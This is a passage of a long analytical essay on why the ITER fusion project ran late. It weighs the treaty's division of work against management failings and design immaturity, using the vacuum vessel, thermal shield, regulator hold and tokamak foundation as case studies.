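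This answer concedes much of the case against the treaty, because if the members could lend the Director-General more authority in 2015 without amending it, they could have done so in 2007. It also risks explaining any outcome, by crediting good years to cooperation and blaming bad years on the treaty. A fairer test is to take one component that went badly wrong and ask which of its problems came from how the members divided the work.

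### One steel ring, two makers

Critics of the treaty have for years used the vacuum vessel as their example, and it is the obvious one. The vessel is a double-walled steel ring that will hold the plasma and form the first barrier against a release of radioactive material. It consists of nine sectors of about 440 tonnes each. In 2006 the negotiators gave 80% of the main vessel to Europe and 20% to South Korea, which came to seven sectors and two. They gave the thermal shield, a set of cooled panels that fits tightly around the vessel, to South Korea alone. Both components later turned out to be defective, so the shield is a useful comparison.

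Hyundai Heavy Industries won the contract for the two Korean sectors in 2010, according to The Asia Business Daily's *HD Hyundai Heavy Industries Completes Fabrication of Core Component*. Europe's agency, Fusion for Energy, hired a consortium of Italian firms. Fusion for Energy's *Working together on ITER's vacuum vessel* reports that South Korea began about a year before Europe.

Each sector consists of four segments and contains more than a kilometre of welds. Heat from the welding bends the steel, yet the finished sector has to be accurate to within a few millimetres. The two makers dealt with this somewhat differently. Kim gives narrow-gap arc welding as the basic process for the first Korean sector, with electron beams for some of the supports. Fusion for Energy describes the use of electron beams on at least one subassembly of a European sector.

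By 2015 Bigot considered the arrangement a mistake. Each maker had its own manufacturing techniques and tolerance margins, and had to build its own mock-ups to prove that its methods worked. Any modification affected other components, which led to almost endless exchanges between the ITER Organization, the agencies and the factories. He put the cost so far at tens of millions of euros and blamed the way the treaty had set up the organisation.

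Bigot was asking for more authority at the time, so he had an interest in describing the old system at its worst, but this is the clearest evidence that the split itself wasted money. The sum is small for ITER, since even €90 million would be less than half a percent of a €20 billion project. The lost time may have mattered more, but Bigot didn't estimate it.

In April 2015 the new project board set up a joint vessel team, which the treaty had always allowed the members to form. The ITER Organization later described staff from the centre, four domestic agencies and their contractors meeting in South Korea, and credited the team with making document review and approval much faster.

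Bigot had also written that it was too late and too expensive to reverse the decision on how to make the vessel. The next year the members partly reversed it by moving two of Europe's seven sectors to Hyundai, which left Europe with five and South Korea with four. The treaty required the consent of the members concerned, and they gave it. The original allocation was evidently less rigid than its critics suggested, though this change came ten years after the negotiators drew it up.

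In early 2017 the project expected the first sector, number 6, to be ready to ship by the end of that year. Hyundai finished it in April 2020. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reported that the sector had met all the ITER Organization's technical specifications. Seven permanent inspectors, two of them representing the French nuclear regulator, helped check 45,000 inspection points.

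### Joints that did not fit

Welding machines will join the nine sectors inside the pit where the reactor stands. Each sector has a specially shaped edge, called a bevel, and custom-made steel strips called splice plates bridge the gap to the next sector. Noh, Rodilla Hoyo and colleagues report in *Recovery of ITER Sector Modules from Critical Issues* that the ITER Organization's engineers measured the first three sectors and found that the edges varied too much in thickness for the automatic welding process and too much in position for the machine to follow. In some places the inner and outer edges were so close together that the tools would have hit the steel.

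Hyundai made all three sectors, numbers 6, 7 and 8, in Korea. Europe did not deliver its first sector until late 2024 at the earliest. Nuclear Engineering International had reported that the first weld would join sectors 6 and 7. Differences between Korean and European methods cannot explain why two sectors from the same factory were hard to join.

Sector 5, the first from Europe, needed the same repair as Hyundai's sectors. Noh and colleagues conclude that the factories should have machined the edges after finishing all the welding that distorts them. Both makers appear to have had the same difficulty, and a single supplier that welded and machined in the same order would probably have had it too.

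The argument for blaming the treaty is stronger here. Hyundai built the sectors, but the ITER Organization had hired a different contractor, ENSA, to weld them together, so Hyundai would not have to deal with a bad joint. The ITER Organization could also withhold only South Korea's credit, not Hyundai's payment. This gave it less leverage than an ordinary customer has, though many ordinary customers also buy a part from one firm and pay another to install it. The ITER Organization did have access to the factory, since five of the seven inspectors came from its own vessel team. More authority over Hyundai would have helped only if someone had noticed the problem in time.

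### Corroded pipes from a single supplier

The thermal shield keeps the vessel's heat away from the superconducting magnets. Cold helium gas flows through pipes welded to its panels. In December 2021, acceptance tests found leaks in the pipes on three panels. The cause was stress corrosion cracking. Chlorides left behind when the panels were coated with silver had opened cracks in metal that the welding had left under stress. In places the cracks ran through the full thickness of the pipe wall, about two millimetres.

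The leaks had occurred only in the roughly 1 kilometre of piping around the equatorial ports, so at first they seemed to be a local problem. But in September 2022 the engineers found shallow cracks in the other 23 kilometres as well. They decided to replace all the piping, because nobody would be able to reach the shield once it was in place between the vessel and the magnets.

South Korea had sole responsibility for the shield, so the division of work between members does not explain the chlorides. This is the clearest case of an error by a single supplier, and it did at least as much harm as the misfitting joints.

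The ITER Organization's own decisions also played a part. In May 2022, five months after the first leaks, a preliminary analysis pointed to corrosion. That same month the assembly team lowered the first complete module (a vessel sector, its shield and two magnet coils) into the pit. The engineers already knew that the sector's edges were out of tolerance and planned to correct them in the pit, but they later found too little room there for the tools. In November 2022 the ITER Organization decided to lift the module out and take it apart. The sector and the shield would have needed repair in any case, but the treaty had not required the team to install them first.

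### The regulator's hold on assembly

Under French law, ITER needs permission from the nuclear safety authority, ASN, to pass certain points in construction. One of these, set in November 2013, covers the assembly of the reactor. The ITER Organization applied in February 2021, and ASN refused a year later. Its letter (ASN 2022) lists seven reasons, and only the last concerns the misfitting sectors.

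The other six concern the design of the plant and the evidence that it would be safe. The expected neutron exposure exceeded the design maximum. The radiation maps did not show that workers would be protected, and the shielding was unfinished. Extra shielding would add weight, and the ITER Organization's model of the building did not include recent weight changes. The model also omitted some earthquake and accident loads, as well as existing damage, such as a gap between the foundation slab and some of its earthquake bearings. Estimates of how much radioactive material an accident could release were also highly uncertain.

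Most of this was the ITER Organization's own work. It is responsible for the safety case and has full authority over the staff who prepare it, so Iotti's first premise hardly applies. The central team probably cannot finalise some of the machine's weight while seven agencies are still designing the parts, but that doesn't explain the missing earthquake loads.

ASN also urged the ITER Organization to avoid any hard-to-reverse step with the misfitting sectors. Perrier (2022), who headed the organisation's safety department, gave a milder account in *Tokamak assembly hold point*, describing the hold as a ban on welding the first two sectors together and saying that it had not affected the schedule. The ITER Organization went ahead with the module on that understanding. In its annual report for 2022, ASN said it still could not decide whether to lift the hold and had asked for a new file containing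 the finished design.

The hold was therefore a serious obstacle, but the project was already late for other reasons. Internal estimates obtained for Scientific American's *World's Largest Fusion Project Is in Big Trouble, New Documents Reveal* put the delay at about 17 months in November 2021 and 35 months by June 2022. An ITER spokesman attributed roughly three years of delay to late components and supply problems and another two years to the defective sectors and shields, though he expected the two delays to overlap. The treaty view would predict late components, but the pandemic and the difficulty of making the parts would also delay them.

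### Repair and the last delivery

The ITER Organization hired the repair companies itself. Its *Component repair* describes three contracts signed in the summer of 2023. INOX India would repair two sets of shield panels, with an option for five more, and the South Korean firm SamHong would make two new sets. An Italian consortium would repair the sectors. One of its two members, Ansaldo Nucleare, was also helping to build Europe's sectors, so a firm working for one supplier was now repairing the other supplier's sectors.

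The repairs are some of the better evidence for the treaty view. In an emergency, the central organisation chose its contractors by competitive tender and dealt with them directly, which it could not do for the original parts. But it did so under the existing treaty, and the repairs had their own problems. Some panels sat in humid air at a port after a customs inspection and arrived at the repair works covered in corrosion spots. Investigators then found that the silver coating was thinner than the specification required. The engineers removed it and polished the bare steel, which they expected to reflect heat almost as well.

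To repair a sector, the team scanned its edges to within a tenth of a millimetre. Welders added metal where the edge was too low, and portable milling machines clamped to the sector cut it to its final shape. The ITER Organization's *Vacuum vessel repair* describes the sector as being as heavy as a jumbo jet and subject to nuclear regulations. Assembly resumed in September 2024, and the first two repaired modules went into the pit in April and June 2025. Noh and colleagues put the whole recovery at about three years.

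South Korea delivered its fourth and last vacuum vessel sector in November 2024. Europe's fifth arrived in October 2026, sixteen years after the work began, according to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026). The director of Fusion for Energy said his team had built on lessons from the Korean work. Hochwarth (2026), in *Der 1400-t-Hub war nur der Anfang*, describes the twelve robots that are meant to weld the sectors into a single ring without distorting it.

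### What a single supplier would have changed

If one company had made all nine sectors, the project would have needed only one set of mock-ups and one set of approved methods. The company would have applied what it learned on the first sector directly to the second, without waiting for a joint team of several agencies. The members gave up these savings when they divided the work on the vessel.

However, a single supplier for the sectors would not have removed most of the boundaries between members. For one completed module, Hoist Magazine lists shielding from India, a port from Russia and magnet coils from Japan, as well as lifting equipment from South Korea and Europe. All of these would still have had to fit together if Hyundai had made Europe's sectors.

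Having Hyundai build all the sectors might also have taken longer. It delivered its first sector in 2020 and its fourth in November 2024, an average of about seventeen months between sectors. At that pace, five more would have taken until about the end of 2031. Hyundai would surely have added workers and equipment for a larger order and finished sooner than that, but it would have had to work much faster to match the two suppliers' finish in October 2026. A fault in its method would also have affected every sector, just as the chlorides put every set of the thermal shield at risk.

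## The view that management was to blame, and the 2013 assessment

The way the members divided the machine does little to explain the corroded pipes or the safety evidence that the French regulator rejected. Perhaps the people in charge ran ITER badly. The main evidence for this view is the 2013 management assessment. Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014) quotes a warning from its executive summary: "The project is in a malaise and could drift out of control." The assessment also described the leadership as "weak" and lacking a sense of urgency.

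### Three American assessors and a restricted report

US officials told GAO that American negotiators had pressed for the treaty's regular management assessments. Madia & Associates, an American firm, conducted the third. Fusion Power Associates' *ITER Council Focuses on Management* (2014) lists the team as William Madia, who had directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory from 2000 to 2003; T. J. Glauthier, who had been deputy secretary at the US Department of Energy; and Charles Shank, a retired Berkeley professor. Oak Ridge and the Department run the American domestic agency, so the assessors had close ties to one of the seven members. But an Indian team had raised many of the same issues in 2011, so the complaints were not peculiar to Americans.

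The Council's advisers were worried too. In March 2013 its management committee held an extraordinary session on the schedule, only the second such session in the committee's history, according to the May issue of Fusion Power Associates' *ITER Update* (2013). The July issue of *ITER Update* (2013) describes the science committee reviewing the technical causes of delay.

Madia's team reported in October 2013. The Council received the results in November and promised a plan of action, according to the ITER Organization's *ITER Council takes important management and technical decisions* (2013). It accepted the findings at a special session on 13 February 2014. It then restricted the report to a few senior managers and Council members, as Science revealed two weeks later. Iotti, the new chair, said the Council feared that people who did not know the treaty would think the project was a major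 failure.

Despite the restriction, Raffi Khatchadourian, a journalist who had investigated ITER for several months, published the executive summary on The New Yorker's website. *How to Manage Such a Complex Program* (Claessens, 2020) states that the full report has never been officially released. GAO's auditors read it, which makes their account especially useful.

### Nine of the eleven recommendations

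The assessors made eleven recommendations. *Status Report of the ITER Project* (Motojima, 2013), a set of slides for an American audience, echoed several, and officials and journalists described others in 2014. Together these accounts cover nine of the eleven. The table paraphrases those nine in no particular order, and its second column follows from the treaty's division of powers.

| Recommendation | Who could carry it out |
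|---|---|
| Create a project culture | Director-General |
| Instil a nuclear safety culture | Director-General |
| Strengthen systems engineering | Director-General |
| Simplify the ITER Organization's bureaucracy | Director-General |
| Cut the number of senior managers | Director-General, with the Council's approval |
| Draw up a realistic schedule | Director-General and domestic agencies, with the Council's approval |
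| Align the interests of the ITER Organization and the domestic agencies | Director-General and domestic agencies |
| Make the Council take difficult decisions and hold members to account | Council |
| Speed up the change of Director-General | Council |

The accounts do not identify the other two recommendations. One may have concerned recruitment, since the assessors criticised how the project filled its posts. They intended all eleven as a package and warned that the project would not improve much if the Council adopted only a few.

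### A research culture on a building site

The assessors took a project culture to mean, roughly, the habits of people who must build something by a certain date. In a passage that Claessens quotes, they found the ITER Organization's culture "more academic and research oriented". This led to long debates and slow progress. They also found that many of the best ideas "were never heard nor expressed" and that nobody took responsibility for key decisions.

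An organisation can debate at length and still not hear its best ideas. A debate can go on for months if nobody has the job of ending it, and staff may keep quiet about subjects they know to be unwelcome. Physicists often have good reason to leave a question open until they have better data, but on a construction project an open question costs money every week because factories and builders are waiting for the answer. In June 2013 disputes over the design stopped work on the reactor's circular foundations, and according to Science it did not resume for eight months.

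The assessors wanted new leaders who had managed large projects. They also suggested that consultants from industry devise measures of the project's culture, and hoped for "a sense of excitement" at every meeting. The advice on culture is the vaguest part of their recommendations. Excitement is harder to measure usefully than the number of late drawings, because managers could easily raise survey scores without building anything faster.

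A nuclear safety culture requires staff to treat design changes and inspection records as safety matters from the start, because the regulator will later ask for proof. In July 2014, Frank Rusco, a director at the US Government Accountability Office, told the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology that ITER lacked such a culture (*Fusion*, 2014). The French government had licensed the plant less than a year before the assessors reported. The regulator's objections in 2022 suggest that the weakness outlasted the reforms.

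### Too many managers, chosen partly by passport

The assessors judged the central management inflexible and top-heavy. One cause was a rule that the nationalities of senior managers and of the staff as a whole had to reflect the members' shares of the funding. According to Science, the assessors identified an entire level of management that the organisation could remove. Rusco told Congress that ITER had too many layers of decision-making and made decisions at too high a level. He thought this mattered more than differences of language and culture.

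Suppose an engineer wants to move a cable tray by 20 centimetres. If the request passes through four managers in turn and each takes two weeks, the answer takes eight weeks, and any of the four may send the request back. If the engineer's section head could decide alone, the answer would take two weeks. A project with thousands of such requests loses a lot of time to successive approvals, even when every manager is competent.

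Allocating posts by nationality also makes surplus managers hard to remove. A member that regards a senior post as part of its share has reason to oppose cutting it, and the treaty requires unanimity on the main management structure. One member could therefore protect a layer of management that the other six thought useless. Iotti told Science that these inefficiencies "were built in with the full consent of the parties".

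### Parts without enough attention to the whole

Systems engineering is the work of making sure that separately designed parts function together. Systems engineers decide what the whole machine must do, divide those requirements among its parts and control the interfaces between them. It is their job to find omissions like the connections that the members forgot to assign when they divided the machine.

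Rusco testified that ITER had no systems engineering culture, although it was a huge and complex system with suppliers all over the world. Without one, each member could deliver a length of pipe that meets its specification, and the cooling circuit could still fail because nobody had calculated the flow through all of it. Iotti acknowledged that poor handling of interfaces with the agencies had contributed to the delays.

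In his slides of December 2013, Motojima promised to organise the work by system as well as by component. He put two chief engineers in charge of integration, one for the plant and one for the core of the machine, and the organisation later began hiring more systems engineers. Because he could do all of this with his own staff, this failing is harder to blame on the treaty than most, although integration would still depend on seven agencies sending accurate information on time.

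### A schedule that staff could not challenge

The assessors' most damaging finding about the leaders, as GAO reported it, was that senior managers had insisted on keeping the 2010 schedule even after staff had worked out dates they considered more realistic. Staff could not openly challenge the schedule.

The official schedule therefore left out known delays. American project staff told GAO that it did not allow for a 30-month delay in preparing the construction site. Motojima acknowledged in his own slides that it was inconsistent with a 23-month delay to the tokamak buildings. Iotti testified that when the project missed a milestone, it simply set a new date.

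Motojima reported that the project achieved roughly 52% of its planned reference milestones from August 2012 to August 2013. At that rate, a project falls nearly six months further behind schedule every year. In August 2013, first plasma was officially scheduled for November 2020, a little over seven years away. At the same pace, the remaining work would have taken about fourteen years and ended in 2027. Milestones differ in size, so this is only a rough illustration of the gap between the official schedule and the project's actual pace.

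The same slides give a success rate of 92% up to June for critical milestones, such as those for the vessel, the magnets and the buildings. Motojima called these "forecasted" milestones, which probably means the project had already moved their dates to match its latest expectations. If so, the project had become fairly good at predicting the next few months but was still falling far behind its plan. He acknowledged that the project was "not successful in reducing the number of delayed milestones".

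A schedule that is not credible harms the agencies as well as the ITER Organization, because each agency plans its manufacturing around the official dates. An agency that delivers on the official date may have to store its part for years, but if it plans for a delay, it may cause that delay. The American office based its August 2013 estimates on its own guess at the real schedule and added a year in case the guess was wrong. Other agencies had the same reason to keep private schedules. Eight of the ten experts GAO interviewed said the US government lacked the information it needed from ITER and the other members to plan its share properly.

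Patricia Dehmer, a senior official at the US Department of Energy, told Congress of rumours of large cost increases and delays, many of which had been deliberately kept quiet. A Director-General who announced a later date would have had to ask seven governments for more money. This was a strong reason to delay the announcement, but it does not excuse stopping staff from discussing the problems.

### A Council that waited for everyone to agree

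The assessors also severely criticized the Council for avoiding or delaying difficult decisions, which they blamed on its reliance on consensus. They told it to make these decisions openly even when members disagreed. Iotti told Physics Today that they had urged the Council to "start acting like the board of directors that you are".

A company's board wants the company to succeed, but each Council delegate also represents a government with its own agency and factories. Science reported that when the ITER Organization and an agency were in conflict, the agency sometimes bypassed the managers and had its Council delegates put pressure on them. A Director-General who expects this will hesitate to refuse an agency's requests. Iotti considered the antagonism between the ITER Organization and the agencies one of the project's biggest problems.

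The meetings were badly organised as well. Iotti testified that the people who prepared them did not bring forward the tough issues, and that the agendas listed many topics without ranking them. The Council could spend days on trivial matters without reaching a conclusion.

The United States complained that the Council was passive, but it had never submitted a formal proposal on which the Council could vote. Its officials had instead written papers on the schedule and passed them to other members. They told GAO that earlier chairs had put off any real discussion of the delays and had run meetings mainly to obtain consensus. GAO still recommended that they make a formal proposal.

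### Why the earlier assessments changed so little

Assessors had criticised the management in 2009 and 2011. In 2013, Madia's team found that the Council had not acted on many of the 2009 recommendations and that the problems remained. The Council had chosen only a few recommendations to act on each time, which may be why Madia's team insisted that it adopt theirs as a package. A new schedule, for example, would do little good if staff still could not say when it was wrong.

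The assessors were also in a weak position, because they reported to the Council, one of the bodies they criticised, and had no further power once they had delivered their report. If the Council needed consensus to act on a recommendation, any member that disliked it could wait for the matter to lapse, even if the recommendation was to stop relying on consensus.

The change of leader in 2010 may have reduced the pressure to do more. Motojima's appointment was part of a wider shake-up of the management, and members could reasonably have expected a new head to fix the problems the 2009 team had found. The problems continued after the change, which is some of the best evidence against putting all the blame on Motojima, though the members may also have chosen two unsuitable heads in a row.

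Iotti told Physics Today that the difference in 2013 was the Council's attitude. The assessors had written more harshly than their predecessors, and a new chair wanted to act. According to *FES Update and the FY 2015 Budget Proposal* (Synakowski, 2014), the United States had also told every member of its "high level of unease". Some senators were threatening to end US participation. The press reported the findings only after the Council's decision in February, so publicity cannot explain that decision, but it probably made it harder for the members to drop the matter.

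### Trouble at Europe's agency

Madia's team assessed the ITER Organization, but the members' side also had problems. In 2013 the European Parliament received a report on Fusion for Energy that it had commissioned from the consultants Ernst & Young. Research Professional News (2013) reported that the consultants found Fusion for Energy's decision-making "cumbersome" and "ill-adapted", and concluded that it had not been fit to operate when it gained autonomy from the European Commission in 2007.

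Fusion for Energy, the European agency, had money and control over contracts but still made decisions slowly. This weakens the claim that ITER's trouble came from the Director-General's lack of both. A defender of the treaty view could reply that the agency is also shared by many governments, so it has a smaller version of ITER's problem.

The American agency, which belongs to a single government, was rated much better in the same years. GAO found that its schedules had all the characteristics of reliable schedules, and that its cost estimate had most of the characteristics of a reliable estimate. The United States still could not commit to a final cost or date, largely because the international schedule was unreliable. An agency could evidently be managed well under the treaty, but this could not make up for poor management at the centre.

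Fusion for Energy's director resigned in November 2014. Pietro Barabaschi, who would later lead the whole project, took over as acting director on 1 March 2015 and drew up a reform plan, according to Fusion for Energy's *2014-2015 Progress Report to the Council of the European Union*.

### Motojima's defence

Motojima accepted all the recommendations, presumably including the one to replace him sooner. He told Physics Today that controlling costs had been one of his biggest priorities since 2010 and that he was "pushing through dramatic changes" in the organisation's structure and culture.

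Motojima had tried to bring the agencies closer from the beginning. His *Implementing the Project Board* (2010) described a new board that met regularly to share information and help him make decisions. The central organisation and the seven agencies later met as the Unique ITER Team, which the ITER Organization called a forum for "airing every difficulty". But sharing information did not give him control of the agencies' budgets. Physics Today's *New ITER head is confident the fusion energy project will succeed* (2015) reported that until 2015 the Director-General had very little money to spend at his discretion on changes, and needed the Council's approval to draw on other reserves.

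In December 2013 Motojima asked the Council for "more authority and flexibility" to carry out his plan. The timing was bad because the Council had just received advice to hurry his departure. In March 2015 it gave his successor, Bernard Bigot, wider authority and a reserve fund. The members had evidently come to agree that the post was too weak, which supports Motojima's complaint. But Bigot set his conditions before he took the job, when the members needed him to accept, and Motojima had lost that advantage years earlier.

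Motojima and Iotti also disagreed about appointments. Motojima said he had sometimes been unable to give key posts to the most qualified people regardless of nationality. Iotti replied that Motojima had always been able to do so but had not always been willing to resist political pressure.

The treaty partly supports Motojima, because the Council appoints senior staff and can do so by weighted vote. He could argue for a candidate, but a group of members could insist on someone else. Iotti is partly right too, since a determined head could have forced the members to outvote him openly. Bigot later told the Council that he could not manage the project properly unless he could hire for experience and skill, and after that only the appointments of his two deputies needed its approval. This change would have been unnecessary if Motojima had already been free to choose his senior staff.

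People who had worked closely with ITER officials also criticized Motojima personally. Speaking anonymously, they told Science that he insisted on consensus and met every day, outside the normal management structure, with a group of staff who were all Japanese. He declined to comment. A head who cannot freely choose his senior managers may well turn to people he trusts, but managers outside the group would have found it hard to know who was making the decisions. That would have worsened the problem of ownership that the assessors described.

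### The reforms of 2014

In February 2014 the Council "unanimously approved implementation of management reforms", according to the ITER Organization's *ITER Council Approves Actions to Improve Project Management* (2014). But Iotti told *Science* that the Council had endorsed Motojima's reorganisation only temporarily, because it was not convinced this was the final answer, and had asked for more justification.

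The Council changed its own meetings first. In June it approved all the uncontroversial items as a package, in one vote, which left the rest of the meeting for the difficult ones. Any member could still take an item out of the package for discussion. The change took little effort and needed no new powers, so the Council could have made it years earlier.

According to Synakowski (2014), in *DOE/FES Perspectives*, it also set up three working groups to deal with the succession, the performance of the management, and relations between the ITER Organization and the agencies. The third group, which had the hardest task, consisted of the most senior people from each agency, with a senior ITER Organization official in the chair.

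Iotti described the procedure they were developing for joint decisions. Staff would study a disputed question and present the advantages and drawbacks of each option to an executive group of the ITER Organization and all seven agencies. The group would settle the matter with the Director-General, who would then announce a decision the agencies had already accepted. This kept the Director-General formally in charge, as the treaty and French nuclear law required. If the group could not agree, the question would go to the Council, where a member could still block it. Iotti expected the procedure to help with most disputes but not all.

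The ITER Organization was slower to cut managers. Motojima had promised in his slides to reduce the number of directorates by 30%. By July 2014 the organisation had cut senior managers by about 25% and begun to pass decisions down to the people technically competent to make them. The Council was considering a cut of about 50%. The organisation also took computer-aided design back from outside contractors, which Iotti said saved money and time.

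The new schedule began with a plan for 2014 alone, which the agencies and the ITER Organization built from detailed schedules of their own work and checked against the staff and money they had. Managers were to review the critical tasks every month. The good run of milestones early that year came under this plan. Motojima's slides show that preparations had begun in September 2013, a month before the assessors reported, so the assessment cannot explain all of the improvement.

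The search for a new head took the rest of the year. Iotti led a working group on the succession, and a selection committee met in Paris on 15 July. It chose Robert Aymar, a former head of the particle physics laboratory CERN, as its chair. The committee began assessing candidates in August and met again in Beijing in September. The aim was for the Council to approve a candidate in November. Iotti testified that it made little sense to discuss whether Motojima should leave early until the project had found a successor.

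Bigot took over on 5 March 2015, about seventeen months after the assessors had urged the Council to speed up the change of Director-General. Motojima's term would have ended that June anyway, so the most controversial of the eleven recommendations shortened his time in office by less than four months.

### Leaders or governors

Four of the nine known recommendations concerned things that Motojima, the Director-General, could largely change with his own staff, and these are the clearest evidence against him. The treaty did not require senior managers to silence people who doubted the schedule, and Motojima could hire systems engineers without any foreign government's agreement. Iotti said the assessment could be read as an indictment of Motojima, but he also pointed to obstacles that Motojima did not control.

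The other five depended at least partly on the members. They had agreed to divide posts by nationality and had not acted on many of the 2009 recommendations. They had also agreed to let Japan name the head for a second term and then chosen Motojima, so they were partly responsible if he was the wrong person for the job. On this evidence, the assessors blamed the Council about as much as the managers. Later readers have often treated the report as a verdict on Motojima alone, which is unfair to him.

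None of the nine recommendations required the members to amend the treaty. This counts against the claim that ITER would have run late under any Director-General, since the assessors evidently thought better leaders and a firmer Council could turn the project around. But their task was to judge the management of the ITER Organization, and a team asked to do that will mostly find faults in management. They would also have had little reason to recommend a new treaty that seven governments were very unlikely to ratify. The lack of such a recommendation is therefore only weak evidence that the treaty did no harm.

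The findings, as GAO and Science describe them, also include no estimate of how many months of delay each failing caused. A manager who hides a delay makes it harder to recover from, but did not necessarily cause it. Some parts would have been late even if everyone had been free to report the delays.

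## The view that the machine and national budgets were to blame

Some of ITER's parts were going to be late whoever ran the project, because their designs were unfinished when the seven members promised to deliver them. ITER was also unlike any machine built before. The price of materials later rose steeply, and governments paid for the work out of annual budgets that they could cut. On this view, a single company with an excellent chief executive would also have missed the dates.

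### A design less than half finished

The treaty rested on a scope, schedule and cost that the members had agreed in 2001, according to the European Commission's *The ITER Project Status* (2017). These proved inaccurate soon after work began in 2007. American officials told GAO that in 2006 they had understood the design to be 80 to 90% complete, but it turned out to be about 40%. An international review in 2007 called for extensive changes, and the ITER Organization could not tell the Americans exactly what to build until it had worked through those changes.

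By early 2014 the design was only 55% complete, according to a US Department of Energy review described in Physics Today's *US taking a hard look at its involvement in ITER* (2014). This figure may not measure quite the same thing as the earlier percentage, but if it does, seven years of work had completed only another 15% of the design.

The members could have known better in 2006. *A Star in a Bottle* (Khatchadourian, 2014) reports that the $5 billion estimate was meant only as a guide for dividing the work, and that just about everyone knew it was far too low. One official told Khatchadourian that probably nobody would have wanted to build the machine if the figure had been $15 billion. The unready design explains why the dates were wrong, but the negotiators also had a motive not to look too closely.

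The novelty of the machine also caused delays. The central solenoid has to survive 60,000 pulses of current, and its superconducting wire is brittle. Cable samples that two Japanese companies sent for testing in 2010 were degrading after 6,000 pulses. After more than two years of discussion and trials, engineers solved the problem by twisting the cable more tightly. An American supplier's sample had done well in 2012, but Japan refused to buy from that supplier. A company free to choose its suppliers might have saved some of that time, though it would still have had to work with brittle wire.

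The head of the American project office, Ned Sauthoff, did not think the technology was the main obstacle. In *Statement of Ned Sauthoff* (2014), he told Congress that he foresaw "no prohibitive technological barriers". He had reason to sound confident, because he was defending the project to the people who paid for it. His testimony is also compatible with long technical delays, since a soluble problem can still take years to solve.

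Commodity prices are a weaker part of the case. Iotti listed their rise between 2005 and 2010 among the causes of delay, and GAO names them as one reason the American estimate grew, but gives no separate figure. More expensive steel raises the cost of a part, but delays it only if the buyer has a fixed annual budget and has to spread the purchase over more years, which was roughly the American position.

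### Promising a part before designing it

An estimate for an unfinished design covers only what engineers have thought of so far. Suppose a member promises a cooling system when its engineers have drawn 40% of it. They price the drawn part at €40 million, assume the rest will cost about the same proportionally, and report €100 million. A safety analysis then shows that the pipes must be thicker, and a neighbouring component takes up the space meant for a pump. These changes bring the cost of the finished design to €140 million, even though nobody wasted money and the original estimate was reasonable given the drawings.

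ITER's members had promised parts, whatever they finally cost, so they could not stop at a fixed sum and ask for a smaller system, as they could have if they had each promised, say, €100 million. The later a change comes, the more it costs, because the factory may already have bought tools and neighbouring parts may already be finished.

The European Commission thought the division of responsibilities made this worse. The ITER Organization was largely responsible for the design changes, but the domestic agencies paid for most of them. By December 2015 Europe's agency, Fusion for Energy, estimated the overruns on its contributions in kind at more than €2 billion. The Commission was explaining Europe's own overspending, so it had an interest in blaming the ITER Organization, though it criticised Fusion for Energy too.

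Design work can also reduce costs. By February 2014 the Americans had saved about $225 million by simplifying their parts, for example removing pumps and connections from the vacuum systems. But GAO's breakdown of the American estimate shows much larger increases.

| Step from the 2008 estimate to the 2013 estimate | $ million |
|---|---|
| Top of the 2008 range | 2,200 |
| Higher hardware costs as designs developed | +770 |
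| More contingency | +681 |
| International delays and limits on US funding | +544 |
| Larger cash payments to the ITER Organization | +348 |
| Extra parts the United States agreed to supply | +39 |
| 2008 allowance for poorly understood risks, removed | −667 |
| August 2013 estimate | 3,915 |

In 2008 the Department had set aside $667 million for risks it could not yet measure. Hardware costs alone grew by more than that.

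### The halt to the foundations

The tokamak stands on a concrete slab 1.5 metres thick, which rests on 493 earthquake bearings. To keep to the schedule, the project went ahead with the building while large parts of the machine were still undesigned. This is risky in a nuclear building, because the walls have to contain radioactivity and nobody may drill into them afterwards. Stefano Chiocchio, then head of design integration, told Khatchadourian that his team was placing more than 80,000 steel plates in the walls in advance so that equipment could be attached to them later. Europe, which was paying for the building, complained that there were too many plates.

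The trouble with the slab began with the supports above it. ITER's *Crowning the cryostat from below* describes a plan for 18 steel columns to carry the machine and the cryostat, the vessel that surrounds it. Columns support a steady weight well, but more refined models showed that in some accidents the machine could lift or the cryostat could shrink, and the columns would not then transfer the load safely to the slab.

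Early in 2012, engineers from the ITER Organization, Fusion for Energy and its architects began ten months of work on a replacement. They chose a concrete ring, or crown, connected by walls every 20 degrees to the thick radiation shield around the cryostat. One of the walls ran into the space reserved for a magnet's supply line, so they had to redesign the line as well. ITER planned to send the safety case to the French nuclear regulator in January 2013 and to resume work in the pit once the regulator accepted it.

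Khatchadourian heard a different explanation on a tour of the site. To save money, Europe's agency had insisted on a slab half as thick as the design specified, and the regulator decided that this was unsafe. The ITER Organization's engineers then designed the new structure to spread the weight. Both accounts could be true, since a thinner slab would be less able to take concentrated loads from columns. But ITER's article doesn't mention Europe's saving, and the two accounts differ on what was to blame.

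The length of the halt depends on which part of the slab one counts. Science dated the stoppage from June 2013 and put it at eight months, but ITER's article implies that work in the pit had already stopped by the end of 2012. In April 2013 workers were still building a full-size mock-up to practise laying the steel reinforcement, according to ITER's *Where rebar meet* (2013). They poured the first concrete on 11 December 2013, at a corner of the slab away from the reactor (ITER, *Warm concrete in the chilly dawn*, 2014). *Closing in on the centre* (Elbez-Uzan, 2014) reports that the regulator kept the central part on hold until 10 July 2014. Workers then poured the nine central sections in seven weeks.

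Any builder would have found the slab slow to build, even though the contrast between seven weeks of pouring and well over a year of argument and redesign suggests that construction was the easy part. Fusion for Energy's *The first floor of the Tokamak complex is completed* says that the slab was the first concrete on the site that had to meet the full set of nuclear safety requirements. It also had to hold steel plates placed to within three millimetres in some spots.

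The other views also explain part of the halt. Rem Haange, ITER's technical director, said in Nature's *Fusion project struggles to put the pieces together* that the building's designers needed data on the equipment it would house, but that when he arrived in 2011 the domestic agencies had not supplied "a single piece of data". If so, the design was immature partly because seven agencies were slow to share data. A central manager also chose to start the building early. The problem was hard because of the machine, and the project's organisation probably prolonged it.

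Dehmer (2014), in *Statement of Dr. Patricia Dehmer*, told Congress that the tokamak building had put the whole project about three years behind schedule. The Council had just concluded that the building was determining the schedule for the rest of the project.

### What the science committee found in May 2013

The Council's science and technology committee examined the schedule from a technical point of view at its fourteenth meeting. According to Fusion Power Associates, the committee's list of technical causes included some that were partly managerial, such as quality control and configuration control. Configuration control means making sure that everyone works from the same approved version of the design. If a factory builds a part from last month's drawing and it doesn't fit, the technical problem has an administrative cause.

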